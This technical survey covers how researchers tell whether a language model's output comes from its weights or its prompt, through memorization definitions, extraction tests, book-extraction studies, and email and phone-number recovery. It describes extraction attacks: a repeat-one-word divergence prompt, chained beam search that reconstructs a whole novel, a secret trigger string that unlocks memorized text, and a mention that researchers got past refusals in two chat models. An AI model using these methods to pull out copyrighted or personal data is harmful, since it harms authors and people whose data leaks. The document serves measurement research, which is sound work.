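# Measuring how much of a language model's output comes from its weights and how much from the prompt

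## What the weights and the prompt each bring to an output

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by continuing the text it is given. Apart from chance, its output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever anyone later types. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions and any documents a search tool has fetched. When a model produces a page of a novel or a person's email address, the content may have come from the weights, the prompt, or both. The difference matters to a court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a book, and to a laboratory that needs to know whether a model contains dangerous knowledge or only rearranges what the user already had.

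The question became a public dispute in December 2023, when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles, and it presented outputs that matched them for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the prompts were manipulative and untypical. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the suit by arguing that a toothpick infringes too, because its length, measured finely enough and converted to binary and then to English, contains any article. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) answer with a simpler example, a "model" that outputs its own prompt. It produces a *Times* article when the prompt contains that article. The same is true of the toothpick, because directions precise enough to find the article are another way of writing it down. ChatGPT's outputs, by contrast, continued with text from the newspaper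 that was not in the prompt.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Cooper (2026) estimates in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that fifty tokens of English come to roughly 37 words. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule then picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the few dozen most probable tokens, so the output varies from run to run.

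The probability that sampling produces a whole text is a product:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

and so on to the last token. Such products soon become tiny, so it is easier to work with surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, in bits. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Take, for illustration, a text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its probability is 1/64 and its surprisal is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Sampling would yield it about once in 64 tries, and each further bit doubles that number. As for real sizes, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, put fluent model-written prose at about 1.4 bits per token (they use another unit, the nat) and random strings of letters and digits at several times as much.

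The choice of decoding rule can reverse the result of a yes-or-no test of whether a model reproduces a passage. Suppose each token of a 50-token passage is the most probable next token, but with a probability of only one half. Greedy decoding then reproduces the passage every time, while sampling would produce it about once in 10^15 tries. Now suppose every token is nearly certain except one, which is a close second. Greedy decoding then never produces the passage, but sampling often does. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, gives this dependence on the decoding rule as one reason to look at the probabilities themselves. A yes-or-no test also fails to distinguish a near miss from a complete miss.

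The calculation is harder for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pass (2026) explains in *The Value of a Prompt* that the probability of the final text is then an average over all the reasoning that might have come before it. A few rare lines of reasoning that happen to make the text likely can dominate that average.

### Four questions about one text

We call the text or fact whose origin is in doubt the target. People ask at least four different questions about it, often at the same time.

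One is membership, which is whether the training data contained the target. If the developer has published the data, anyone can check. Otherwise researchers have to infer the answer from the model's behavior, using methods called membership inference. These methods rely on the fact that models tend to give higher probabilities to texts from their training data than to other texts. But a plain sentence gets a high probability even if it wasn't in the training data. The strongest methods, as described in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), therefore compare the model's score on the text with the scores of other models trained with or without it.

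The signal is faint in large language models. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that eight methods did little better than chance on email addresses in 25 languages. This is partly because training typically passes only once over trillions of tokens, as Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*.

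Another question is whether the model has memorized the target, meaning that its weights store information about that particular training text beyond general knowledge of the language. Researchers have proposed several precise definitions of memorization, and *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) finds none that the whole field accepts. Memorization implies membership, since training can't store a text it never included, but a text can be included in training and leave nothing particular to it in the weights. A high probability doesn't prove memorization either, since, as Potts notes, many strings that a model has not memorized are also highly probable.

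Cooper distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction (getting the target out), which is a fact about its outputs. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap for *The Da Vinci Code* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model 50 tokens of the novel at a time and computed the probability of the next 50, then did the same with a book by the same author that appeared after the model's training. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored higher than any of the author's own prose in the later book, and the researchers count that share as memorized. Only 12.3% of the novel would come out word for word within 100,000 tries, and the least probable of the memorized passages would take roughly 3 × 10^21 tries.

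A failed attempt to extract training data from a model shows little about what its weights hold. In late 2023 a team led from Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model began to produce other text, some of it copied from the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that the model had already memorized those passages, and that only the way of showing this was new.

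The last of the four questions is whether the content of a particular output came from the weights or from the prompt. The answers to the other three do not settle it. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat after them the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did. It repeated equally well a parody about a diner that they had written for the purpose. The monologue was very likely in the training data and may well be in the weights, but here the prompt supplied it. In much of the argument over the *Times* suit, people mixed up these questions, answering the newspaper's allegation of memorization with evidence about how somebody had prompted the model.

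The prompt may itself include text that a model wrote. Amin and colleagues point out that words a person typed look identical in a transcript to words the same person pasted from an earlier session with a model. The transcript can therefore show that the prompt contained the content, but not who composed it.

### Six test cases

The six cases below differ in how the content reaches the output. Apart from the speech, the particulars are invented for illustration.

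| Test case | What the prompt contains | What the model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The copied text | A passage and a request to repeat it | The passage |
| The count | A request to count from 1 to 1000 | The thousand numbers in order |
| The stock phrase | "We apologize for any" | "inconvenience this may cause" |
| The famous speech | A request for the Gettysburg Address | Lincoln's speech, some 270 words |
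| The guessed email address | A name, Maria Keller, and the firm she works for | "maria.keller" at the firm's domain |
| The passphrase | A meaningless string of 12 letters and digits | A long secret text that training taught the model to give in reply |

The copied text is easy to attribute because all of its content is in the prompt, and the weights add only the ability to follow an instruction. Cooper and colleagues tested this kind of copying on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data is public, using 3,000 texts from that data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both kinds at the same rate, so success at repeating a text doesn't show whether the weights hold it.

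In the counting example, a five-word prompt produces a very long output, but nobody would say the model had to memorize the list. The prompt gives a rule and two endpoints, and the ability to count comes from the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise the example in a footnote and leave such prompts in a gray area. Lists of numbers surely occur in the training data, but the output does not depend on any one of them. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* that a model can reproduce a repeating or incrementing sequence perfectly even if that sequence never appeared in training.

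The stock phrase also comes from the weights, as general knowledge of English rather than memory of a particular apology. The two are hard to separate because stock phrases come in all lengths. The ordinary prose that Prashanth and colleagues found a family of open models reciting was largely web-page boilerplate, liturgy and software licenses, long passages that appear many times in the training data. A license is as formulaic as an apology, but a reader could not reconstruct one just from knowing English well. Extraction tests find both kinds of text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) looked at passages where a model, given 32 tokens, outputs the next 32 exactly. They class a significant proportion of these as guessed, meaning that about half or more of the continuation follows from the opening.

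Intuitively, nearly all of the famous speech comes from the weights. The title identifies one of the many texts they hold but gives almost no information about its wording, so a competent reader who had never come across the speech could not write it from the title.

A competent reader could, however, write the guessed email address. The name and the employer are clues, meaning parts of the prompt from which someone could work out part of the target without having seen it before. The model takes the letters from the prompt, and its weights supply the convention that companies join a first name and a surname with a dot. Luo and colleagues found a multilingual model completing addresses in this way whether or not they had occurred in its training data. But the same address might also appear on a web page in the training data, in which case the model could have memorized it and the output would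 look the same.

The passphrase case is harder because two reasonable methods of assigning credit give different results. The first is to ask where the text could have been stored. Twelve random letters and digits carry at most about 62 bits, while a secret text of 1,000 tokens carries about 1,400 bits, even at the 1.4 bits per token of easy prose. The passphrase is far too short to contain the text, so the text must be in the weights. In Cowen's toothpick example, by contrast, the directions had to be as long as the article.

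The secret text is practically impossible without the string and practically certain with it. The copied text is also very improbable without its prompt and nearly certain with it. Measuring only how much the prompt raised the probability therefore attributes almost all of both outputs to the prompt, even though the secret text was in the weights and only the copied text was in the prompt.

The famous speech causes less trouble because more than one prompt can produce it. Its title is enough, and its first line or a question about Lincoln at Gettysburg may be too. Only one string produces the secret text, so only someone who knows that string can extract it. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a closely related case, in which a single prompt with a reserved trigger made the model output a text verbatim. Commonly used audits, which score a text by the probability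 the model assigns to it, did not flag it.

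## Extraction tests: can the model be made to reproduce a text?

The most direct way to find out whether a model's weights hold a text is to try to make the model reproduce it. A tester gives the model a prompt and compares the output with a passage from the training data. If the output matches the passage and the prompt did not contain it, the weights are the obvious source. Extraction tests differ in which prompts they allow, how many tries the model gets and how close the match has to be, and these choices heavily affect the result.

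### Three definitions

The most common test measures discoverable memorization. The tester cuts a training text into a prefix and a suffix, usually fifty tokens each, gives the model only the prefix, and decodes greedily. The text counts as discoverably memorized if the model outputs the true suffix.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training text extractably memorized if an adversary with no access to the training data can construct any prompt that makes the model output it. They treat the figure for discoverable memorization as an upper bound on extractable memorization and successful attacks as a lower bound. The first is an upper bound because the tester supplies a prefix that a real attacker would have to guess. It is not a firm bound, because sampling and longer prefixes both reveal memorized texts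 that the usual discoverable test misses.

The broader definition, extractable memorization, wrongly counts text that the model copies from its prompt. A discoverable test excludes this case because the tester may supply the prefix but not the suffix. Under the extractable definition, the prompt can be an instruction to repeat a passage, followed by the passage itself. A model can be made to output any training text this way if the text is short enough to fit in the prompt, so the definition counts all such texts as memorized, as Dang and Mohaisen (2025) object in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*. Denying the adversary access to the training data does not solve the problem, because the adversary can have a copy of the passage from elsewhere.

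Cooper and colleagues recount in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that the first study of extraction from large language models, in 2021, disallowed such prompts. Their own definition instead adds two conditions. The model must be more likely to produce the text than it would be to produce comparable texts from outside its training data under the same procedure, and it must be nearly certain to produce the text within a realistic number of tries.

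The famous speech also satisfies the "some prompt" definition, correctly in this case, because its wording comes from the weights. But the definition doesn't take into account what the prompt contains, so it doesn't distinguish the speech from the copied text.

A discoverable test of the speech would prompt the model with Lincoln's first fifty tokens, which cover the first sentence and a few words of the second. If the model succeeds, its weights can supply roughly the next 37 words. To test the rest, the tester has to move further along, supplying more of the speech each time. Five manuscript copies of the speech survive, with small differences in wording, so the model might fail to match exactly merely because it recites a different copy from the tester's.

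### The chance of at least one hit

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let q be the probability that a single sample, drawn after the true prefix, is the true suffix. The chance that n samples all miss is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a model prompted with the start of the text has a probability of at least p of producing the rest at least once in n samples.

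For example, if a suffix has probability q = 0.01 of appearing in any one sample and greedy decoding does not output it, the standard test does not detect it. The chance that at least one of 100 samples reproduces it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 samples, the chance is about 95%.

Hayes and colleagues report a case from Pythia 12B, one of a family of open models with public training data. Greedy decoding failed to reproduce the suffix because its 37th token was only the second most probable. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

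The tester can calculate q without drawing samples by running the prefix and suffix through the model together and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. When Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia texts, the model produced the suffixes as often as the formula predicts. This method requires the token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't disclose.

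Hayes and colleagues don't set a reasonable number of tries for the formula, because it depends on the information at stake. Someone trying to extract a credit card number, for example, can check each candidate elsewhere, so one correct output among many wrong ones is enough.

### How long and how close a match must be

A short match is weak evidence of memorization, because a model can also produce short runs of text that it never saw in training. When Cooper and colleagues tested ten-token matches on Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B completed passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it. Nasr and colleagues required a match of at least 50 tokens. They chose this minimum by comparing recent news articles with an older training set. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also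 discarded outputs with too little variety, such as lists of numbers, which a model may continue by counting.

The minimum match length matters even more when a tester pools many outputs. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study, reported that models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90% of a book after further training. Cooper objects that the study generated a hundred outputs for each excerpt and counted any run of five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. For a book of 300 excerpts, that makes 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times as much text as the book, and many ordinary five-word phrases will match by chance. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which could leak some of the wording. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as real extraction.

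Exact matching underestimates extraction, because a single changed comma turns a success into a failure. To correct for this, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all suffixes within a few edits of the true one. When Llama 1 13B is tested on a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, greedy decoding gives slightly different wording, so the exact test fails. The exact suffix has a probability of 14.3%, and adding two close variants, one of them the greedy output, brings the total to at least 35.8%.

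Even two substitutions in a 50-token suffix allow more than a trillion variants, too many to score one by one. The method instead searches for the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of near-verbatim reproduction. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, this raised the share of passages counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had zero probability of being reproduced exactly but a probability above 85% of being reproduced nearly verbatim, so exact tests miss them.

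### Model size, duplication and famous quotes

The best-known results on what makes extraction succeed come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which ran the discoverable test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Extraction rose with model size, by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase, and with the number of times a text appeared in the training data. It also rose with prompt length. The largest model, with six billion weights, completed 33% of the texts after 50 tokens and 65% after 450. The researchers deliberately filled their sample with duplicated texts, so these percentages show the trends but are a poor guide to how much of the whole training set can be extracted.

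Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could produce the same trend. Carlini and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a model family of similar size trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of comparable size. The text GPT-2 completed was mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. Most of the GPT-Neo result therefore reflected memorization.

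Dang and Mohaisen found a different trend on 95 famous quotes from the Pile. They ran the discoverable test on five Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights and recovered 67%, 76%, 73%, 55% and 46% of the quotes, from the smallest model to the largest. They propose a different criterion, which requires several different prompts that each produce the quote. By that criterion, the share rises from 20% in the smallest model to 84% and 83% in the two largest. The large models had evidently not lost the quotes, so the decline on the discoverable test reflects the test more than the weights. The sample is small, though, and as the paper states the discoverable test, a quote can be split into prefix and suffix anywhere, even just before the last word, which would leave very little to remember.

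### Two hundred books, fifty tokens at a time

An average over a training set can hide a text that the model has memorized in full. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured books individually in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, computed the probability each model gave to the second half given the first, then moved ten characters forward and repeated the process. This produced about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*.

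They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and they defined a book's coverage as the share of its characters that lie in at least one such suffix. This threshold is strict, even though 0.1% sounds low. It allows at most about 10 bits of surprisal over 50 tokens, whereas fluent model-written prose, at 1.4 bits per token, would have 70 bits over the same length.

Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some almost completely. On average it had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, yet its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Nearly half of *Harry Potter* still counted as memorized at a threshold of 50%, where the model gives the exact words at least half the time. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel from the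 same collection, stayed below 0.4% in every model. At the 50% threshold it was higher in the small Pythia 12B than in Llama 3.1 70B, so a bigger model doesn't always memorize more of a given book.

As a check, the researchers ran the test on Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They extracted only four short stretches of text from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. All were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4's training data very probably included them from other sources. Extracting a text therefore shows that the weights hold the words, but not which document they came from.

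### What a longer prefix adds

A longer prefix makes the test more sensitive. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Cooper and colleagues measured coverage of about 12.5% in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. But 800 tokens, or about 600 words, also give the model the characters' names, the setting, the style and any pattern in the text. The longer prompt may simply make the next words easier to guess.

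A longer prefix hardly helps a model reproduce ordinary prose that it did not see in training. The same researchers tried prefixes of up to 800 tokens from a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, no suffix reached a probability of one in 10^15. The gain on *Beloved* must therefore come almost entirely from wording already in the weights, which the longer prefix helps to bring out.

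*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), however, lists patterned passages that models completed exactly even though researchers had filtered them out of the training data. One is a run of dates, much like the counting case, and another is a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. In the list of presidents, the prefix supplies the format, while the names and years come from the weights, as general knowledge that the model didn't have to learn from any single document. The completion test gives both lists the same result as a passage of *Beloved*.

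The earlier finding that extraction grows with prompt length depends partly on where the prefix stands in the model's input. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that short prefixes worked best at the very beginning of the input, and that longer prefixes there reduced recall. Recall also fell when a prefix was moved further into the input, and longer prefixes were then needed to extract much text.

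In practice, other text often comes before the prefix, such as instructions or documents fetched by a search tool. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how such text affects extraction, using some 50,000 web passages from the Pile. The study tested three open models of seven or eight billion weights, with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and suffixes of 32 tokens. Each prefix appeared alone, after the most closely related of about 68,000 documents, and after the least related one. A suffix counted as exposed if its probability exceeded about one in nine million, a far looser threshold than the one in the book study.

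Prefix length mattered more than the preceding document. In Llama 3 8B with no preceding text, the number of exposed passages grew from 116 with a 32-token prefix to 384 at 64 tokens and 659 at 128. The researchers measured the overlap between two conditions as the number of passages exposed in both divided by the number exposed in either. Between no preceding text and a related document, the overlap ranged across models from 0.68 to 0.73 at 32 tokens, 0.84 to 0.91 at 64, and 0.91 to 0.95 at 128.

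Nearly all the passages that changed status were close to the threshold. Preceding text pushed passages below it more often than above it. After the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama 3 8B gave the next 32 tokens a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. The probability rose to about one in 6,700 when those lines came after a retrieved text that began with a question about words for a lover of silence. The weights were the same both times, so a test that used only the opening lines would have missed a passage that the model could produce. For borderline passages, a single pass or fail result depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the weights.

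The chat format had a much larger effect. A chat program inserts a marker where the assistant's turn begins. When Satvaty and colleagues put that marker between prefix and suffix, measured memorization fell sharply in all three models, so they left it out of their main tests. With the marker in place, the model has to answer the prefix rather than continue it, and the training text contained no such marker. A low score for a chatbot can therefore come from the format alone.

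### Whole books from an opening line

To cover a whole book 50 tokens at a time with the window method, the tester must already have the book and enter at least half of it in prompts. The study of open-weight models therefore included a second experiment in which the tester supplied almost none of the text. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and let it continue 50 tokens at a time. Each step used beam search, a decoding method that follows several promising continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program fed the output back in as the next prompt and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens.

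The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison in which 1 means identical. The only other help was a chapter heading, which the program inserted wherever the model produced an end-of-text signal. In the first chapter, the output differed from the researchers' copy in a line about a borrowed motorbike. The output's version matched editions printed before 2004, and the publisher later changed it. The model had therefore reproduced a real version of the line that was in neither the prompt nor the researchers' copy.

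Models that companies offer as chat services are harder to test because the tester can't choose the decoding rule or see the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized. In the first phase, they supplied the opening of a book and asked the model to continue it word for word. If the continuation was roughly right, they moved to the second phase, in which they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any more of the book's text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers had to overcome safeguards first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

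Outputs this long are never perfect copies, so the researchers needed a measure that forgives small slips without rewarding chance matches. They first found the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and threw away anything under 20 words. They then joined what remained across gaps of up to ten words and threw away anything under 100. The matching words in the surviving blocks, divided by the length of the book, give the near-verbatim recall. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

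| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure is little evidence of how much of the book its weights hold. Recall was 10% or less for most of the other books. The first phase failed on all four models for a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

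These blocks are strong evidence that the wording came from the weights. The request and the opening contain almost none of it, and no one could guess 6,000 words of a novel from its first sentence. Ahmed and colleagues did not know what was in the training data, but they could infer from blocks this long that it included the text.

Both studies also found content that their measures do not count. GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and much the same events, but in different words, so its recall was zero. Llama 3.1 70B, given the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, wrote a different story that included two of the novel's characters by name. A model's output can thus contain a good deal of what it learned from a book without reproducing any passage long enough for an extraction test to count.

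## Controls for clues in the prompt

If a model correctly guesses Maria Keller's email address from her name and employer, an extraction test counts that as a success, just as it would if the model had recited a memorized novel. Researchers have tried to correct for this by excluding prompts that reveal too much of the answer, checking whether the model produces the same words after unrelated prompts, and giving the same prompt to an untrained model.

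### How much of the target is already in the prompt

Luo and colleagues count a recovered text as memorized only if the prompt contained little of it. They call this cue-resistant memorization, and they measure what the prompt gives away with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string of characters that prompt and target share ÷ length of the target

The score runs from 0 to 1. Before comparing the texts, they convert everything to lower case and keep only letters and digits. For phone numbers they keep only the digits. For email addresses they score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length.

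Suppose the prompt is "Maria Keller, Tolvera, email:" and the target is maria.keller@tolvera.com. The prompt contains "mariakeller" and "tolvera" in full, so the overlap is 1. If the address were mkeller@tolvera.com, the longest string its first part shares with the prompt would be "keller", and the overlap would be 13/14, or 0.93.

Luo and colleagues collected email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, the public web text their three models were trained on. They gave each model the 100 tokens before each address or number and decoded greedily.

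| Model | Target | Recovered | Average overlap, recovered | Average overlap, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 13B | Email addresses | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT 13B | Phone numbers | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT 1.3B | Email addresses | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT 1.3B | Phone numbers | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2 560M | Email addresses | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2 560M | Phone numbers | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

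A further control was to count only targets whose overlap with the prompt was below a cap. With a cap of 0.5, recovery of email addresses fell to nearly zero in every language. Almost all the phone number successes disappeared unless the cap was as high as 0.9. In many of these successes, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Half of the 13B model's phone number successes came from French text, which had many near-duplicate numbers.

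A second test gave the models little more than a person's name. The 13B model produced 172 correct email addresses, 143 of them at Gmail. In those 143, the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name, with an average overlap of 0.95. The model had apparently combined the name with the most popular mail provider. Only three of the 172 were among the addresses it had recovered from their original context.

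A few successes do look like memorization. The 13B model recovered one address from Belarusian text with an overlap of zero and one phone number from English text with an overlap of 0.20. When Luo and colleagues asked it for phone numbers given only a country code, 2,074 of the numbers it generated (0.28%) were real, a rate they consider negligible. The prompt gave no clue to any particular number, though some of the matches may be due to chance.

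The overlap score counts shared characters, so it misses clues that require inference. A model could infer the digits 2512 from a mention of Christmas Day, which shares no characters with them. A name in Belarusian, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet, can have zero overlap with an email address that could be guessed by transliterating the name. When Luo and colleagues tried names alone, they saw successes in non-Latin languages only if the name was in Latin letters, so these models probably did little transliterating. A stronger model could do much more, and anyone relying on the score would then mistake its guesses for memorization.

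A bigger gap is that the score doesn't account for how common a phrase is, because it compares the continuation only with the prompt. In the stock phrase, "We apologize for any" and "inconvenience this may cause" have no two consecutive letters in common, so the overlap is 1/25, or 0.04. That is below any reasonable cap, so the phrase would count as memorized.

The models are also small and old, so the low recovery rates may understate what larger models store. Recovery of email addresses rose almost fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but the overlap of the recovered addresses hardly changed, which suggests that the larger models were mostly better at guessing. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, an English model with six billion weights, on emails from the energy company Enron, which are in its training data. GPT-J recovered 0.95% of the addresses. The overlap averaged 0.77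 for recovered addresses and 0.55 for missed ones, a much narrower gap than in the multilingual models. Luo and colleagues did not test whether models memorize personal details from later training, such as fine-tuning on a company's own records.

### Words that are likely after any prompt

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) deals with common wording instead. A suffix can have a high probability after its prefix because the model has learned to associate the two, or just because the suffix is common. In the paper's example, a model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" even if it has memorized no such sentence.

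Write P(s | p) for the probability of a suffix s after its true prefix p, and P(s) for its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A model has prior-aware memorization of the pair if

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n.

The first condition is that the model is reasonably likely to output the suffix. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 1% for suffixes of four tokens and 0.01% for suffixes of 50. The second condition is that the true prefix makes the suffix much more likely than an arbitrary prefix does. To estimate P(s), they average the suffix's probability after each of 5,000 texts drawn from the training data. The method needs token probabilities and a sample of the training data, but no retraining.

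As a check, they compared the ratio with counterfactual memorization, which measures how much better models do on a text when it is in their training data than when it is left out. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and picked 50 passages that each end in a name. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each passage, they trained another model without that passage but kept any other occurrences of the name. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, which is good enough for ranking texts but leaves about half the variation unexplained. The sample is also small.

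Tiwari and colleagues then tested Llama and OPT, two families of open models, with up to 13 billion weights. In the largest models, 55 to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The failure rate was highest for four-token names. The ratio was 2.9 for "is a tributary to Saginaw Bay" and 3,358 for "misguided members of the Autonomie Club". Even among 1,000 sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% of those that met the first condition failed the second.

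The result for names is more convincing than the result for long passages. In the OPT models, only 4 to 29 of the 50-token passages counted as memorized, depending on the model and the value of n. The published ratios for long passages are also oddly low, with a maximum of about 10. Fifty tokens of easy prose have a surprisal of about 70 bits, so if a model gives such a passage a probability above 0.01% after its true prefix, the ratio should be at least 10^17. The published examples may include passages that fail the first condition, or the scores may be on another scale. Either way, the low ratios make the percentage for long passages hard to interpret.

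The share of sequences that passed both conditions generally fell as the models grew. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models reproduce more text by generalizing. It could also mean that larger models memorize some texts so strongly that they produce them after many different prefixes, which would raise P(s) and lower the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their small experiment, where the ratio leveled off for the most strongly memorized passages.

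Suppose, for illustration, that "inconvenience this may cause" has a probability of 0.6 after "We apologize for any" and an average probability of one in ten million after random web text. The ratio is then six million, which looks like strong evidence of memorization, but the phrase counts as memorized only if the ratio exceeds the threshold n. Tiwari and colleagues set n separately for each model, as the average ratio for a handful of stock sentences such as "Please let me know if you have any questions", each cut in half. This makes it harder for formulaic text to count as memorized, though the apology's ratio could still be above or below n. At least one of the stock sentences used to set n will also exceed it, unless all their ratios are equal.

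This test wrongly counts the guessed email address as memorized. A model has practically no chance of writing maria.keller@tolvera.com after a random web page, so the ratio is enormous. The random prefixes show that the address is not a common string, but they contain neither Maria's name nor her employer, so they can't show how much those clues helped. Another measure, the prompt value, uses the same ratio to represent the prompt's contribution instead. An auditor who wanted to exclude both common wording and copied clues would also need the overlap score.

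### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Prashanth and colleagues sort extraction hits mainly by what the training data contains. They took the passages that the Pythia models complete exactly, with 32 tokens as prefix and 32 as suffix, and divided them into three classes:

- A model *recites* a text that occurs at least six times in the training data.
- It *reconstructs* a text that repeats itself or counts upward in regular steps.
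- It *recollects* a text that fits neither description.

Reconstructed text, such as the series "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" or the counting case, is the clearest example of a hit that a model can work out from the prompt. The number of reconstructed passages barely rose with model size, which suggests that even the smallest models had learned to continue simple patterns. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of hits in the 70-million-weight model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-weight model. Recited passages were the majority of hits at every size.

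Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that the two patterns they check for don't cover everything a reader could deduce, and some of the computer code they class as recollected follows more complicated templates. The predictability of the prompt is a further hint. Models were more likely to complete recited and recollected passages when the prefix was unpredictable, but this did not hold for reconstructed ones. An unusual prefix usually has only one continuation in the training data, so it identifies a particular passage, whereas a predictable one can begin a common template.

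*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* gives some idea of how many hits are deducible. The researchers removed every exact copy of the passages a model had completed and trained a new model on the remaining data. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Near-copies and fragments left in the data therefore explain most of the 40%, and deduction probably explains only a small part. However, the stricter filter may also have removed other examples of the same patterns, making them harder to learn.

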